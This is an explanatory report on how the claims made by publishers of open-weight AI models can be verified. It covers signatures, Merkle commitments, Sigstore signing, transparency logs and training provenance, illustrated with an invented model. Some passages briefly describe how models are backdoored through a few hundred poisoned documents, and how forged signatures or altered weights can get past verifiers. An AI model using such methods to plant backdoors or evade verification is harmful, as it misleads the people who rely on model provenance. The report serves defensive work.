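# Verifiable training claims for released AI models: what can be enforced and what depends on adoption

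## What a publisher can claim about a model, and what makes a claim checkable

An open-weight model is an AI model that anyone can download and run on their own hardware. Whoever trains or modifies it (the publisher) uploads the files to a hub, a site such as Hugging Face, Kaggle or NVIDIA's NGC catalog that stores and distributes models. The publisher also makes claims about who made the files, what data and code went into them, and how the model did on tests. People who build on the model rely on these claims but mostly can't check them. Researchers and industry groups have been trying to develop ways to check them, borrowing heavily from software security. They have made much more progress on some claims than on others.

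A user downloads a model as a folder of files. Most of the folder's size is the weights, the billions of numbers that training produced. A configuration file describes the network's structure, such as how many layers it has, and a tokenizer cuts text into the pieces the network processes. Some folders also contain program code that runs when the user loads the model. *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, 2025) lists the whole folder as 27 gigabytes for Mistral-7B, a model with about seven billion weights, and 2,276 gigabytes for Llama-3.1-405B. The files come with a model card, a page on which the publisher describes the model's intended uses, test results and risks, and usually something about its training.

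### Why users take the card on trust

Meiklejohn and colleagues are blunt about model cards: users have to take them at face value, because nothing stops a publisher from lying.

The documentation is also thin. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, scored the official documents for each of 41 model releases on 24 yes-or-no criteria about pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a mass of text. The 27 open-weight releases met 5.19 criteria on average. The other 14, whose publishers also gave substantial access to training code and data, averaged 16.07, partly because that access itself earns points. None of the 41 met the criterion on overlap between training data and test questions. Some publishers described removing certain test questions, but not for all the evaluations that mattered. Publishers also don't reliably disclose more over time. Comparing successive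 releases within model families, Islam and Zaman counted 38 criteria lost and 28 gained. These scores measure only how much publishers disclose, so a publisher could score well even if every figure were invented.

Even when a publisher releases a model's weights, dataset and training script, users will struggle to tell whether they belong together. Openness largely solves this problem for open-source software, because users can compile the published code and compare the result with the program on offer. Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues (2026) argue in *Can Open Be Too Open?* that the same check fails for language models. Current large-scale training is not deterministic, so running the same code twice on the same data gives different weights. A user who retrains the model and gets different weights therefore hasn't shown that the publisher's claim is false, and very few users could afford to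 retrain it.

Aguirre and Millet (2024), in *Verifiable Training of AI Models*, had reached much the same view two years earlier, and they add that the publisher need not be malicious. Competition, and the experimental way in which developers build models, give an ordinary company reasons to under-report how much training went in and how many unplanned changes it made along the way. (Millet's company, Mithril Security, builds secure-hardware tools for this very problem and so has an interest in the diagnosis. Zingg and colleagues, at ETH Zurich, have no such product to sell.)

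### Five claims about one model

Take an invented model, Tern-7B, with seven billion parameters (the usual word for the individual weights). Its publisher makes five claims:

1. These files are ours.
2. This code, running in this environment, built them.
3. We trained the model on dataset D.
4. We trained it on nothing else, and in particular not on benchmark B.
5. The model has no backdoor.

Benchmark B is a public set of test questions. A model trained on those questions can score well on them even if it isn't very capable, so claim 4 matters a lot to a buyer who chooses models by their scores on B. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a model shows only when a particular trigger is present, such as a certain phrase in the input.

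The claims get harder to check going down the list. Anybody with both files can test whether they match. A claim about what code and data the publisher used is about something that happened once, on the publisher's own machines. To establish that the publisher used *nothing else*, somebody has to account for everything that went into training. A claim that the model has no backdoor is about what the model would do on inputs that nobody has tried yet, rather than about how it was trained.

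### Digests, signatures and commitments

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, called the file's digest. SHA-256, a common choice, produces a 64-character digest whether the file is a one-line note or all of Tern-7B's weights. According to the glossary entry *hash function* from NIST, the American standards institute, an approved function must be one-way and collision-resistant. One-way means that nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a digest chosen in advance. Collision-resistant means that nobody can feasibly find two different inputs with the same digest. In practice, two people who compute the same digest hold the same file, and changing even one of the model's seven billion weights changes the digest.

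A digest doesn't show who published it, however. An attacker who replaces the files on a hub can also replace the digest printed next to them. The publisher therefore needs a digital signature. It generates two matching keys, keeps one private and makes the other public. It uses the private key to compute a signature over the digest. Anyone with the public key can then confirm that the signature matches the digest and that only the holder of the private key could have produced it. The user still has to know that the public key belongs to the publisher, and signing systems exist in large part to establish this.

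Digital signatures depend on mathematical problems that are assumed to be too hard to solve in a reasonable time. In a joint statement of December 5, 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the affected schemes, but they excluded NIST's post-quantum standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* quotes US agencies as seeing no "immediate and widespread threat" from the recent advances in AI. Sigstore, the signing service that Meiklejohn and colleagues adapted for models, uses ECDSA by default, an older signature scheme that is not among the post-quantum standards. A publisher who wants a signature made today to be trustworthy in ten years has a reason to switch to a post-quantum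 scheme.

A publisher can commit to a fact without revealing it. If dataset D is confidential, the publisher can post D's digest before training starts. If it later gives D to an auditor, the auditor can recompute the digest and confirm that it is the same dataset. A digest used this way is called a commitment. If the hidden data is short or easy to guess, a reader could hash guesses until one matched. The publisher prevents this by hashing the data together with a random number that it also keeps secret.

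If the publisher releases a single digest for the whole of D, an auditor must see all of D to check anything. A Merkle tree avoids this. The publisher hashes each document separately, then repeatedly hashes the digests together in pairs until only one, the root, remains. Publishing the root commits the publisher to every document in the tree. To show that a document is included, the publisher reveals it along with the other digest in the pair at each level, and the auditor recomputes the path to the root. For 100 million documents, that takes about 27 digests, or less than a kilobyte. If the documents are sorted, the publisher can also show that one is absent by revealing the two neighbouring documents it would fall between.

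Meiklejohn and colleagues propose a similar commitment to training data, with additions that keep the other documents private. In their tests, building the structure for 100 million entries took 96 seconds, and proving or checking a single entry took tens of microseconds.

For claim 4, a publisher could use this method to commit to the training set and then prove that no question from benchmark B is in it. However, the proof only rules out exact copies, because moving one comma in a question gives it an entirely different digest. A more serious problem, which Meiklejohn and colleagues raise themselves, is that nothing links the tree to the training run. A publisher can commit to a clean dataset, train on a different one, and still produce valid proofs about the clean dataset.

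### Attestations and the claimant model

A bare signature on a file could mean "we made this" or "this passed our security review", so the signer and reader have to agree beforehand on which. *Software attestations*, part of the SLSA framework for securing software supply chains, describes a way to avoid this ambiguity. An attestation is a signed statement with a *subject* (the artifact, usually identified by its digest) and a *predicate* (whatever the signer asserts about it). One key can then sign any number of different assertions. According to the same page, the signature itself "only denotes who created the attestation".

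The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry project, builds its advice to publishers on statements of this form. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) sorts them into three kinds, each ending in the words "as attested by identity A":

- An integrity claim: "model X has been generated with this digest". For Tern-7B, "these files are ours" belongs here.
- A provenance claim: the publisher generated model X by following process P with inputs I. The claims about code, about dataset D and about the absence of anything else are all of this kind.
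- A generic property claim: "model X has property P", where P might be a benchmark score. "No backdoor" would have to go here.

A cryptographic signature shows who made a statement and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the statement is true. If Tern-7B's publisher signs "trained on dataset D" after training on something else, the signature is still valid. CoSAI warns that signing guarantees nothing about a model's performance, fairness or robustness. However, a publisher cannot easily disown a statement it has signed.

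CoSAI recommends what it calls the claimant model for deciding whether to believe a signed claim. The user first decides whether to trust the identity behind the claim, then checks the signature, and believes the contents if both are in order. If the claim turns out to be false, the user trusts that identity less from then on. Trillian's *Claimant Model* is an earlier and fuller version from Google's software for building transparency logs (public, append-only lists of signing events). In this version, which has more roles, a *claimant* makes a claim, a *believer* acts on it, a *verifier* can find out whether it is true, and an *arbiter* hears about false claims and deals with them.

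The standard example is the web. A certificate authority vouches that a key belongs to a site, and the browser accepts this. Only the site's owner knows whether anybody asked for the certificate, so the owner is the verifier, and the browser's maker can remove a bad authority from its list of trusted ones. The owner has to see the certificate to check it. transparency.dev's *How to design a verifiable system* illustrates this with a phone maker. The signature on an update protects phones well enough until somebody steals the signing key and sends a malicious update to one victim. Nobody else sees that update, so nobody objects. If phones accept only updates that appear in a public log, the maker can spot the forgery.

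Trillian lets the believer either act on a claim at once and rely on verifiers to catch false claims afterwards, or wait for verification before acting. Acting at once is reasonable when little is at stake and the claimant has a good reputation. A hobbyist trying out Tern-7B on a laptop might do so, while a hospital might wait.

Both claims need a verifier, and the web is a poor guide to finding one for training claims. The publisher can verify "these files are ours" by watching the log for models signed in its name that it never released. For "we trained on dataset D", the people who know the answer work for the publisher, which is also the claimant. Trillian's rules require a claim to be falsifiable, and this one is in principle, but a claimant that is its own only verifier won't report its own false claim. CoSAI suggests that hubs could validate claims independently. A hub can recompute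 a digest, but it can't check a training run that took place in someone else's data centre unless the run left evidence. Much of the technical work on training claims can be seen as an attempt to create an independent verifier.

### Training claims and release claims

CoSAI's categories are too broad to work from. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) lists six training claims, which describe how a model was made, and six release claims, which describe the released files and how a user can run them safely.

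| Type | Claim | What the publisher records |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Data lineage | Which datasets, in which versions or with which digests, and how the publisher sampled from them |
| Training | Code lineage | Training scripts, configuration, and the exact saved version of the code |
| Training | Dependencies and environment | Library versions and the digest of the software image that the run used |
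| Training | Hyperparameters | Optimizer, learning-rate schedule, batch size and random seeds, in hashed form |
| Training | Compute context | Type of chip, driver and toolchain versions, in hashed form |
| Training | Run metadata | Start and end times, a checksum of the logs, digests of the output |
| Release | Artifact identity | Name, version and digest, optionally the signer |
| Release | Format guarantees | Use of safe file formats, and exclusion of those, such as Python's pickle, that can run code on loading |
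| Release | Embedded code | Whether the folder contains custom code, converters or loaders |
| Release | Static scan results | What malware and package scanners found, and which versions of the scanners |
| Release | Evaluation and security summary | Basic tests and their hashes |
| Release | Deployment requirements | What access the model needs to network, files and graphics processors |

Tan and colleagues attach the claims to the model's digest because a name like "Tern-7B, latest version" may point to different files next month. Since a digest always identifies the same files, nobody can pass off one model's clean scan report as another's. They want the claims to feed into an admission gate, which accepts, holds or refuses a model according to its evidence. Their four-page position paper contains a plan for experiments but no results yet, and they concede that what provenance can assure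 depends on how widely the ecosystem adopts it.

A user who has downloaded Tern-7B can test most of the release claims directly by recomputing the digest, checking the file format, searching for code, and rerunning the scanner. The user can't test the training claims this way, because the weights contain no readable record of the training data. If the publisher gives only a hash of the settings, the user can't even read the claim until the publisher reveals those settings.

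The list also lacks an entry that Tern-7B would need. It covers which datasets were used in training, but not the claim that no others were used, which is what a buyer worried about benchmark B most wants to see. A claim that the model has no backdoor would have to go under the security summary, and Tan and colleagues accept that static scanning cannot fully detect subtle backdoors.

### Who might make a claim false

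**The outsider** alters files after release, or passes off other files as the publisher's. Meiklejohn and colleagues report that attackers have given models on Hugging Face names resembling those of well-known organisations, and that researchers have found over a hundred instances of malware on the site. In 2023 researchers found 1,681 leaked access tokens for the site, each a possible way into someone's account. A digest alone does not help a user who has gone to the wrong account, but a signature does if the user checks whose it is.

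**The intruder** gets inside the publisher's pipeline, as a hacker or as an employee. According to press reports in October 2024, ByteDance fired an intern for interfering with the training of its models. In such a case the publisher signs in good faith, but the model it signs is not the one it meant to make. CoSAI therefore advises signing as early as possible. A statement signed at the end of training is more useful than the same statement signed at publication, because somebody may have tampered with the files in between.

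**The dishonest publisher** lies about its own model. Signatures do little to prevent this, because the publisher holds the key. It could even sign weights taken from someone else, so a signature supports the claim "these files are ours" only in the sense that the publisher vouches for them.

Zingg and colleagues consider a similar set of attackers but include one that these three leave out, a person who plants poisoned text on websites that publishers are likely to scrape. Because of such an attacker, Tern-7B's publisher can keep a perfectly accurate record of its data and still be wrong that the model has no backdoor. A few poisoned documents are often enough to create one. A dishonest publisher can also use this possibility as an excuse. Zingg and colleagues point out that even when somebody finds a backdoor, it is hard to prove that the publisher put it there, because the data may have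 been poisoned before the publisher collected it.

### What belief can rest on

Faced with these adversaries, a user can have three sorts of reason to believe a claim.

The easiest evidence to provide for a claim is *someone's word*, and a signature verifies whose word it is. A publisher's signature is enough to support "these files are ours" against an outsider's false claim, because the publisher is the authority on what it meant to release. If the publisher itself may be dishonest, its signed claim is only as credible as its reputation. An independent auditor's signature may be more credible, but it still relies on the auditor's word.

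The next kind of evidence is *a machine's measurement*. A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a processor that isolates a computation and signs a statement of what code is running there. (Hardware engineers call this remote attestation, which SLSA warns against confusing with the software attestations above.) If Tern-7B is trained inside one, the evidence about code and data comes from the chip instead of the publisher. Aguirre and Millet write of moving training from "declarative to provable" by similar means. But Zingg and colleagues argue that attested training only shifts the trust, typically to the processor's manufacturer, and the user must also believe that nobody has broken the hardware.

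The most demanding basis for a claim is *a check of the computation*. A checker might repeat selected training steps and compare the results with those recorded, or verify a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a computation ran as stated without revealing its private inputs. *OPEN-1B* (2026) presents a language model whose publishers released the weights, data, recipe and evaluations, together with the full graph of computations from pretraining, so that anyone can verify each operation on each piece of data. A single hash represents the whole run. *Training Witnesses* (2026) describes a system that attests the progress of a training run without requiring trust in the trainer. The system detected attacks on the data in models of 100 million to 2 billion parameters. Tern-7B is more than three times the size of the largest of these models.

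A complete check of a training run doesn't cover how the starting weights and data were produced. If Tern-7B's publisher began from weights already trained on benchmark B, or filled part of dataset D with text generated by another model trained on B, the score on B would be inflated even if every step of the checked run was genuine.

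## Signing the released files

"These files are ours" is the easiest of Tern-7B's five claims to check, and publishers already have a common format for signing files to support it. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues describe this format, OMS, in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, written for the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body. The Sigstore project maintains a free tool, model-signing, that writes and checks OMS signatures. These sources agree that OMS is the right format, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it might seem because Maruseac chairs the model-signing project, co-wrote the paper by Meiklejohn and colleagues, and is an editor of the guide from CoSAI.

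### From a folder to a signature file

When a publisher signs a model, the tool does the following:

1. It hashes every file in the folder. Sigstore uses SHA-256 by default and also supports two other hash functions, BLAKE2 and BLAKE3.
2. It lists each file's path next to its digest. This list is the manifest.
3. It writes the manifest as an in-toto statement, a standard layout for attestations. The files are the subjects, and the predicate type marks the statement as a model signature.
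4. It signs the statement, then packs statement and signature into one envelope.
5. It adds whatever a verifier will need to check the signature, such as a public key or a certificate, and saves everything as a "bundle", normally a file named model.sig.

Signing doesn't change the model's files. To verify them, the tool checks the signature, reads the expected digests from the manifest, hashes the files on disk and compares the two lists.

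Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) explains why older habits suit models badly. If a publisher signs each file separately, somebody can combine this month's weights with last year's tokenizer, and every signature will still pass. Signing the whole folder as a single blob prevents this, but then a user who needs one file must fetch and hash all of them. A manifest fixes the combination and still gives each file its own digest. CoSAI mentions hubs that store the same model in several formats, where a user can check only the version they downloaded. (Red Hat also complains that a blob needs a new signature after every small edit. So does a manifest, although only the edited file needs a new digest.)

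Very large files raise a practical problem. SHA-256 works through a file from start to finish, so extra processors don't help. Meiklejohn and colleagues therefore split a file into chunks C₁ to Cₙ, of one gigabyte each by default, hash the chunks in parallel, and hash the joined results:

H( H(C₁) ‖ H(C₂) ‖ … ‖ H(Cₙ) )

Here H is the hash function and ‖ means "followed by". The result differs from an ordinary digest of the same file, so the verifier has to split the file the same way. According to its documentation, Sigstore's *model_signing* library can detect the right setting during verification.

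Computing time is not a good reason to skip signing a model or checking its signature. On a machine with 128 virtual processors, Meiklejohn and colleagues hashed the 27 gigabytes of Mistral-7B in 0.97 seconds and finished signing in 1.45 seconds. Hashing Llama-3.1-405B took 1,941 seconds, or about 32 minutes. The larger model has 83 times as much data but took about 2,000 times as long to hash because it did not fit in the machine's 240 gigabytes of memory, so the disk became the bottleneck. At the disk speed implied by the Llama figure, a model the size of Mistral-7B would take about 23 seconds to hash, which is probably a better guide for ordinary users. Checking the signature itself adds about six milliseconds.

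A signature covers only the files listed in the manifest, and the publisher can leave files out. The tool skips the housekeeping files of git, the version-control system that hubs use. One example in Sigstore's documentation also skips README.md, where Hugging Face keeps the model card. If a publisher copied that example, an outsider could rewrite the model card's test results and stated uses without causing verification to fail.

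### Choosing a key

The simplest option is for the publisher to generate and guard a long-lived key itself. This needs no outside service, and the publisher can keep the key on a dedicated hardware device. But Sigstore points out that users must get the public key from somewhere an attacker can't tamper with, and that if the private key is stolen, the publisher has to convince them that the replacement key isn't the thief's.

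A company that already runs a certificate system may prefer an organisational certificate, in which a certificate authority confirms that a signing key belongs to the company. NVIDIA signs the models it publishes in its NGC catalog this way, as its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* describes. Users who trust the authority or hold the company's certificate can check any number of the company's signed models, but the company must still protect its private key.

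Sigstore's own method, often described as "keyless", uses a key that exists for a few minutes. Suppose an engineer at Tern-7B's publisher signs as releases@tern.example, an address that logs in through Google:

1. The engineer logs in, and Google issues a token confirming the address.
2. The tool generates a new pair of keys in memory.
3. Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority, checks the token and issues a certificate tying the public key to the address. The certificate is typically valid for ten minutes.
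4. The tool signs the manifest and sends the signature and certificate to Rekor, Sigstore's transparency log. Rekor returns a timestamp and a proof that the entry is in the log.
5. The publisher never needs the private key again.

A user can verify the signature years later, because the timestamp shows that the publisher signed while the certificate was valid. Sigstore's *Security model* presents the certificate's short lifetime as a replacement for revocation, which means telling everybody to stop trusting a key. But the user has to trust more parties. Anyone who controlled Fulcio could issue certificates in any publisher's name until somebody noticed.

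Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* recommends this method as the default for every machine-learning pipeline. That seems right for small publishers, who are more likely to have a well-protected Google account than a well-protected signing key. A company that signs offline or doesn't want a public record of each signing has reason to use a certificate. It could also run a private copy of Sigstore, which the tool supports, but then the public can't inspect the log.

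None of the options is clearly safe for the long term. Sigstore's default signature isn't post-quantum, and neither are the elliptic-curve keys that Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) requires from hardware devices. OpenAI and Anthropic are moving up their own switch to post-quantum cryptography to the first half of 2027. Model publishers can easily follow because the signature is a separate file, so they can issue a new one for an old model without changing the weights.

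### What the log adds, and who has to watch it

Besides providing a timestamp, the log makes it hard to misuse an identity in secret. Rekor would accept signatures on two different folders that both claim to be version 1 of Tern-7B, but both entries would be public, so somebody could notice. Meiklejohn and colleagues therefore slightly overstate the protection when they argue that the log lets users be sure they have the same version of a model as everyone else, and not one prepared for them.

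Trail of Bits, a security firm that works on Sigstore's monitoring software, states in *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (2025) that an entry isn't trustworthy just because it is in the log. If nobody watches for new entries, the log loses much of its value.

The publisher has to watch for its own name, because Fulcio won't. Someone also has to check that Rekor never deletes or rewrites an entry and that it shows everyone the same log. Any third party can do this, and Sigstore's *Threat Model* assumes several monitors that compare what they see.

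A free program, rekor-monitor, does both kinds of checking. A publisher can run it as a recurring job on GitHub, the code-hosting site. Sigstore's *Using rekor-monitor to Scan Your Transparency Logs* describes how a publisher can also search past entries for its own identity after a suspected break-in, which helps to establish when the attacker had access. In December 2025 Trail of Bits was getting the program ready for production use, and a hosted service that would email a publisher about new signatures was still a next step. A company with a security team can manage without the hosted service, but somebody who releases fine-tuned models as a hobby probably won't set up a monitor.

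The tool doesn't log signatures made with a publisher's own key or certificate, so if a thief copies the key, the forged signatures won't appear in any public list.

### Verifying Tern-7B

To check Tern-7B against its model.sig, a user must specify the identity that should have signed it and the login provider that confirms that identity, because the tool has no default for either. The provider matters because a careless one might let people register addresses they don't own.

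The user enters the signer's address, releases@tern.example, and the identity provider, Google. The tool confirms that Fulcio issued the certificate for that address and provider, that the log entry exists and falls within the certificate's ten-minute validity period, and that the signature matches the manifest. It then hashes the files, compares them with the list, and reports success if everything matches. CoSAI advises users to check right after downloading and ideally again just before loading the model, in case something has altered the files on disk.

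IBM's Granite models are a real example of signed releases. In *IBM Granite 4.0*, Soule and Bergmann announced that every Granite 4 checkpoint would ship with a model.sig file. One of the models, Granite-4.0-H-Tiny, has seven billion parameters, like Tern-7B. According to IBM's *Granite*, by April 29, 2026, the company was signing its released language, vision, speech and embedding models, as well as its guardian models, which screen for harmful content.

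IBM tells users to download the full weight files, check that they haven't added, removed or modified anything, and install the model-signing tool. Users then run a verification command that specifies an IBM address, Granite.Preview, as the expected signer and IBM's own login service as the identity provider. The command also ignores git's files. These instructions are on IBM's website, so an attacker who took over the Granite account on Hugging Face couldn't also change the expected identity.

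IBM describes model signing as experimental and warns of breaking changes. The text of its instructions refers to version 1.0.1 of the tool, but the command installs 1.1.1. The signer's address is in lower case in the text and in capitals in the command, so software that compares identities character by character would treat the two as different signers. Soule and Bergmann cite the signatures, together with an ISO certification, as confirming that the models follow best practices for security, governance and transparency. The certification may support that claim, but the signatures show only that somebody with access to the IBM account signed these files.

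### Four failures

If an outsider changes one byte of Tern-7B's weights on the hub, that file's digest no longer matches the manifest and verification fails. Red Hat demonstrated this by signing a two-billion-parameter Granite model, deleting its configuration file and verifying again, which produced the error "Signature mismatch". The user can't tell from this error whether there has been an attack, because an incomplete download gives the same result. This is presumably why IBM's instructions begin with fetching the files properly.

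A more careful outsider changes the weights, uploads them under a similar account name and signs them with an ordinary Google account. The signature and log entry are both valid, and verification fails only because the user specified releases@tern.example as the expected signer. If the user had copied the expected identity from the attacker's model card, verification would have succeeded. A hub could make this worse by showing a "verified" badge without naming the signer.

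The signature doesn't protect the user if an intruder steals the signing identity. Someone who gets into the publisher's Google account can obtain a genuine certificate and sign an altered Tern-7B, and the user's check will pass. Sigstore states that it doesn't handle compromised accounts. It recommends a second login factor such as a hardware key, but the login protocol gives it no way to check whether a publisher uses one. Some publishers sign under the identity of an automated workflow instead of a person's account, so an attacker would need to hijack the workflow.

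If the publisher is watching the log, it will see a signature it didn't make. It can then lock the account, but the forged signature will still verify, because verification is designed to keep working after the certificate expires, which happens within minutes. The publisher has to tell users to reject that model, and users need a blocklist or something like it to act on the warning. The theft of a long-lived key is worse in one respect, because without trustworthy timestamps the publisher may be unable to show which signatures came before the theft and may have to replace all of them.

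The last failure can happen without an attacker. Quantization stores a model's weights with fewer bits so that the model takes up less memory. IBM uses the program llama.cpp to reduce some Granite code models to roughly four bits per weight. If a volunteer does the same to Tern-7B and uploads the result, every weight file has a new digest and the publisher's signature no longer applies, whether the conversion was honest or sabotaged.

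CoSAI therefore wants a new signature whenever somebody retrains, fine-tunes, distils or quantizes a model. If the publisher makes the quantized version, it can sign that too. If the volunteer signs it, the user learns who converted the model but has only the volunteer's word that the conversion was faithful. The user could check by downloading the original, repeating the conversion and comparing digests, provided that the program gives identical output each time. But the user would then have their own quantized copy and no longer need the volunteer's.

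### Three levels of maturity

CoSAI describes three stages through which an organisation's signing might develop:

| Level | What the publisher signs | What this would mean for Tern-7B |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Basic artifact integrity | The files, treated as opaque data | The publisher vouches for this exact folder |
| 2. Signature chaining and lineage | The files and their links to earlier signed models or other dependencies | The quantized copy points back to the signed original |
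| 3. Structured attestations, provenance and policy integration | Detailed statements about how the publisher made the model and what properties it has | A buyer's software can reject a model whose statements don't meet its rules |

The OMS signatures described here, including IBM's, are at level 1. Level 2 would help with the quantized copy, since the user could at least see which original the volunteer claimed to have started from. But the chain is incomplete if earlier links are missing, and CoSAI expects that many organisations will have to work with suppliers who provide only a basic signature. The format can be extended to level 3. Maruseac and colleagues plan to add fields for training data sources, hardware and similar details, and the tool's developers want to include model cards.

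Even at level 1, a user who knows the publisher's signing identity can verify the claim "these files are ours" and detect an outsider's substitutes. Level 3 would let Tern-7B's publisher sign the other four claims too, so users could detect whether an outsider had altered them. But users would still have to trust the publisher that those four claims are true.

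## Recording the data, code and build that produced the model

Tern-7B's publisher claims to have built the model by running particular code in a particular environment (claim 2) and to have trained it on dataset D (claim 3). Nobody can check either claim unless the publisher records which data, code and machines it used, in a form that it can't quietly revise later. Good formats for such records exist, but they do much more to make a record hard to change than to show that it was true to begin with.

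### Committing to a dataset

Suppose D contains a billion documents and is confidential. Before training starts, the publisher commits to all of them by computing the root of a Merkle tree. For a dataset of just four documents, d₁ to d₄, the calculation would be:

root = H( H( H(d₁) ‖ H(d₂) ) ‖ H( H(d₃) ‖ H(d₄) ) )

The publisher signs the root and posts it somewhere that gives it a date, such as a transparency log. Suppose an auditor later wants proof that d₃ was in the set:

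1. The publisher hands over d₃, the digest H(d₄), and the combined digest of d₁ and d₂.
2. The auditor hashes d₃, joins the result to H(d₄), and hashes the pair.
3. The auditor puts the combined digest of d₁ and d₂ in front of that result and hashes again.
4. If the outcome equals the posted root, d₃ was in the committed set.

Each level of the tree halves the number of digests, so a billion documents need 30 levels (2³⁰ is about 1.07 billion). The proof contains one 32-byte digest per level, which makes 30 × 32 = 960 bytes, plus the document itself. Doubling the dataset would add only 32 bytes. The publisher has to keep all the document digests, about 32 gigabytes, or recompute them whenever somebody asks for a proof.

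*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a standard dataset record built around such a root. The paper is a one-author draft submitted to the IETF, which sets internet standards, and it was due to expire on October 2, 2026. The dataset record contains the root, the number of documents and tokens, and the results of a licence audit and a screening for poisoned data. A separate signed record for the weights includes the digest of the dataset record, so a reader can trace the model to the dataset that the publisher committed to.

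Only the publisher can produce a membership proof. A journalist who suspects that D includes one of her articles can't check this from the root alone. She would need the publisher's cooperation and the exact text the publisher hashed. If the publisher's cleaning software removed a footer from the article, the digest of her own copy won't match anything in the tree.

The root also does not show whether the documents are of good quality or whether the publisher had the right to use them. In Sharif's sample record, one field lists every document as licensed and another lists none as flagged by the screening. The publisher fills in both fields, so readers have to trust its claims.

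An auditor can do better by sampling. Because the root fixes the set, the auditor can ask to see the documents at random positions in the tree, and the publisher can't substitute more respectable ones. If 1% of D lacked a licence, a sample of 300 documents would miss all the unlicensed ones only about 5% of the time. But sampling is unlikely to find rare documents. Sharif cites research in which roughly 250 poisoned documents were enough to compromise a model. A sample of 300 from a billion would have less than one chance in 10,000 of including any of them, and would be similarly unlikely to include any of a few hundred questions from benchmark B.

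The biggest gap, which Meiklejohn and colleagues conceded in their own version, is that nothing ties the tree to the training run. Sharif's link between the two records doesn't close it, because the publisher's own pipeline writes the dataset digest into the weights record and could write the digest of any dataset. Committing before training helps a little, because a publisher that faces an accusation two years later can't drop the embarrassing documents from its official dataset. But the publisher could still have committed to one dataset and trained on another.

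If the data isn't secret, the publisher can skip the tree and sign the files, as it does with the weights. Speakers at an OpenSSF (2025) conference described extending the model-signing format to datasets, with one manifest for everything. C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* also describes a signed credential for training datasets. Either method would reveal tampering with the data after signing.

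### Proving a statistic about hidden data

An auditor who samples documents gets to read them. If D consisted of medical records, the publisher might prefer to prove a single figure about the whole set and reveal nothing else. Duddu, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Attesting Distributional Properties of Training Data for Machine Learning*, tried to prove ratios and averages this way, such as the share of women among people in the training data. They tested a method that takes little computation, one that takes much more, and a combination of the two.

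The method that needs less computation infers the ratio from the model. The verifier needs similar data of its own, which it uses to train a thousand small "shadow" models on samples with known ratios. It then trains a classifier to recognise, from a model's first layer of weights, whether that model's data had the required ratio. On one graphics processor, the preparation took about an hour for census data and a little over six hours for X-ray images.

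The classifier was perfect when the required share of women in the census data was zero or 100%. It was close to useless when the required share was 50%, with a tolerance of 10 percentage points either way. When set to wrongly accept no more than 5% of models, it accepted only 13% of those that met the requirement. This matters because anyone who cares about balanced data will probably ask for a share near 50%.

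A dishonest publisher could also fool the classifier by slightly changing the model's first layer and then retraining the other layers to restore accuracy. This always worked on a dataset of academic citations. Training the classifier on altered models prevented it on the citation data, but for some targets in the census data the classifier still accepted up to 35% of altered models. Duddu and colleagues still consider their robustness requirement met, which seems generous.

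The more computationally intensive method uses secure two-party computation. The publisher splits each number *x* in its data into two shares with x = x₁ + x₂ mod Q, where Q is a fixed large number. Either share alone looks random. One independent server receives all the first shares and another receives the second shares. Together, the servers compute the ratio and then train the model on the same shares, without either seeing the data. This method makes no errors if the servers follow the protocol and don't collude. Unlike a Merkle root, it ties the data to a model, because the verifier can compare the model the servers trained with the one the publisher is offering.

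Computing the ratio took very few resources, but the training took between 18 and 35 minutes and transferred between 229 and 1,438 gigabytes, even though the networks were very small. The census network has hidden layers of 32, 16 and 8 units. This makes the method impractical for training Tern-7B. The servers also have to rely on the publisher's labels, so a publisher that recorded some of the men as women could presumably still pass, at least where training doesn't use that column.

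In the combined scheme, the verifier runs the low-computation test on every publisher, and a publisher that it wrongly rejects can appeal to the high-computation test. Alternatively, the verifier sets the low-computation test to reject few honest publishers and spot-checks some of those that pass. This saves a lot of computation when the low-computation test works well. It would save little for a target like 50% women, because most honest publishers would have to appeal.

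For Tern-7B, it might therefore be practical to prove a statistic about D, but not to prove by this method that the seven billion weights came from D.

### Bills of materials

A software bill of materials lists a program's components. SLSA compares it to the ingredient label on food. An AI bill of materials also covers datasets, models and training processes. The two main formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, were both first made for ordinary software. For release claims, Tan and colleagues use a CycloneDX 1.6 bill of materials bundled with scan reports and signatures. They put training claims in separate signed attestations. For SPDX, they cite a 2024 guide to describing AI models and datasets in version 3.0.

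Such a list is most useful when something has gone wrong. If researchers discover that a popular dataset contains stolen medical records, a company with bills of materials for all its models can look up which ones used it. But anybody can write a list, and Sharif objects that SPDX and CycloneDX record a model's lineage as metadata without cryptographic verification.

SLSA decided against using these formats for its own provenance records. A bill of materials describes components in fine detail, while the build platform generates provenance from the outside and can record only roughly what went in. The two can complement each other, because provenance can show how the bill of materials was produced. A bill of materials that the training system generated from the files it loaded is more credible than one that an employee typed up before the launch.

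### Build provenance

A build turns source code into a program that people can run. Many projects do this on a hosted service (a build platform) such as GitHub Actions. Build provenance is a statement of which platform made an artifact, by what process and from what inputs. SLSA's *Build* grades it by how hard it is to fake:

| Build Level | What SLSA requires | Main protection | Whom the verifier trusts |
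|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Provenance exists, though it may be incomplete or unsigned | Against mistakes | The publisher, entirely |
| 2 | A hosted platform generates and signs the provenance | Against tampering after the build | The platform, and every developer who can influence the build |
| 3 | The platform also stops builds from influencing one another and keeps its signing secrets out of their reach | Against tampering during the build | The platform |

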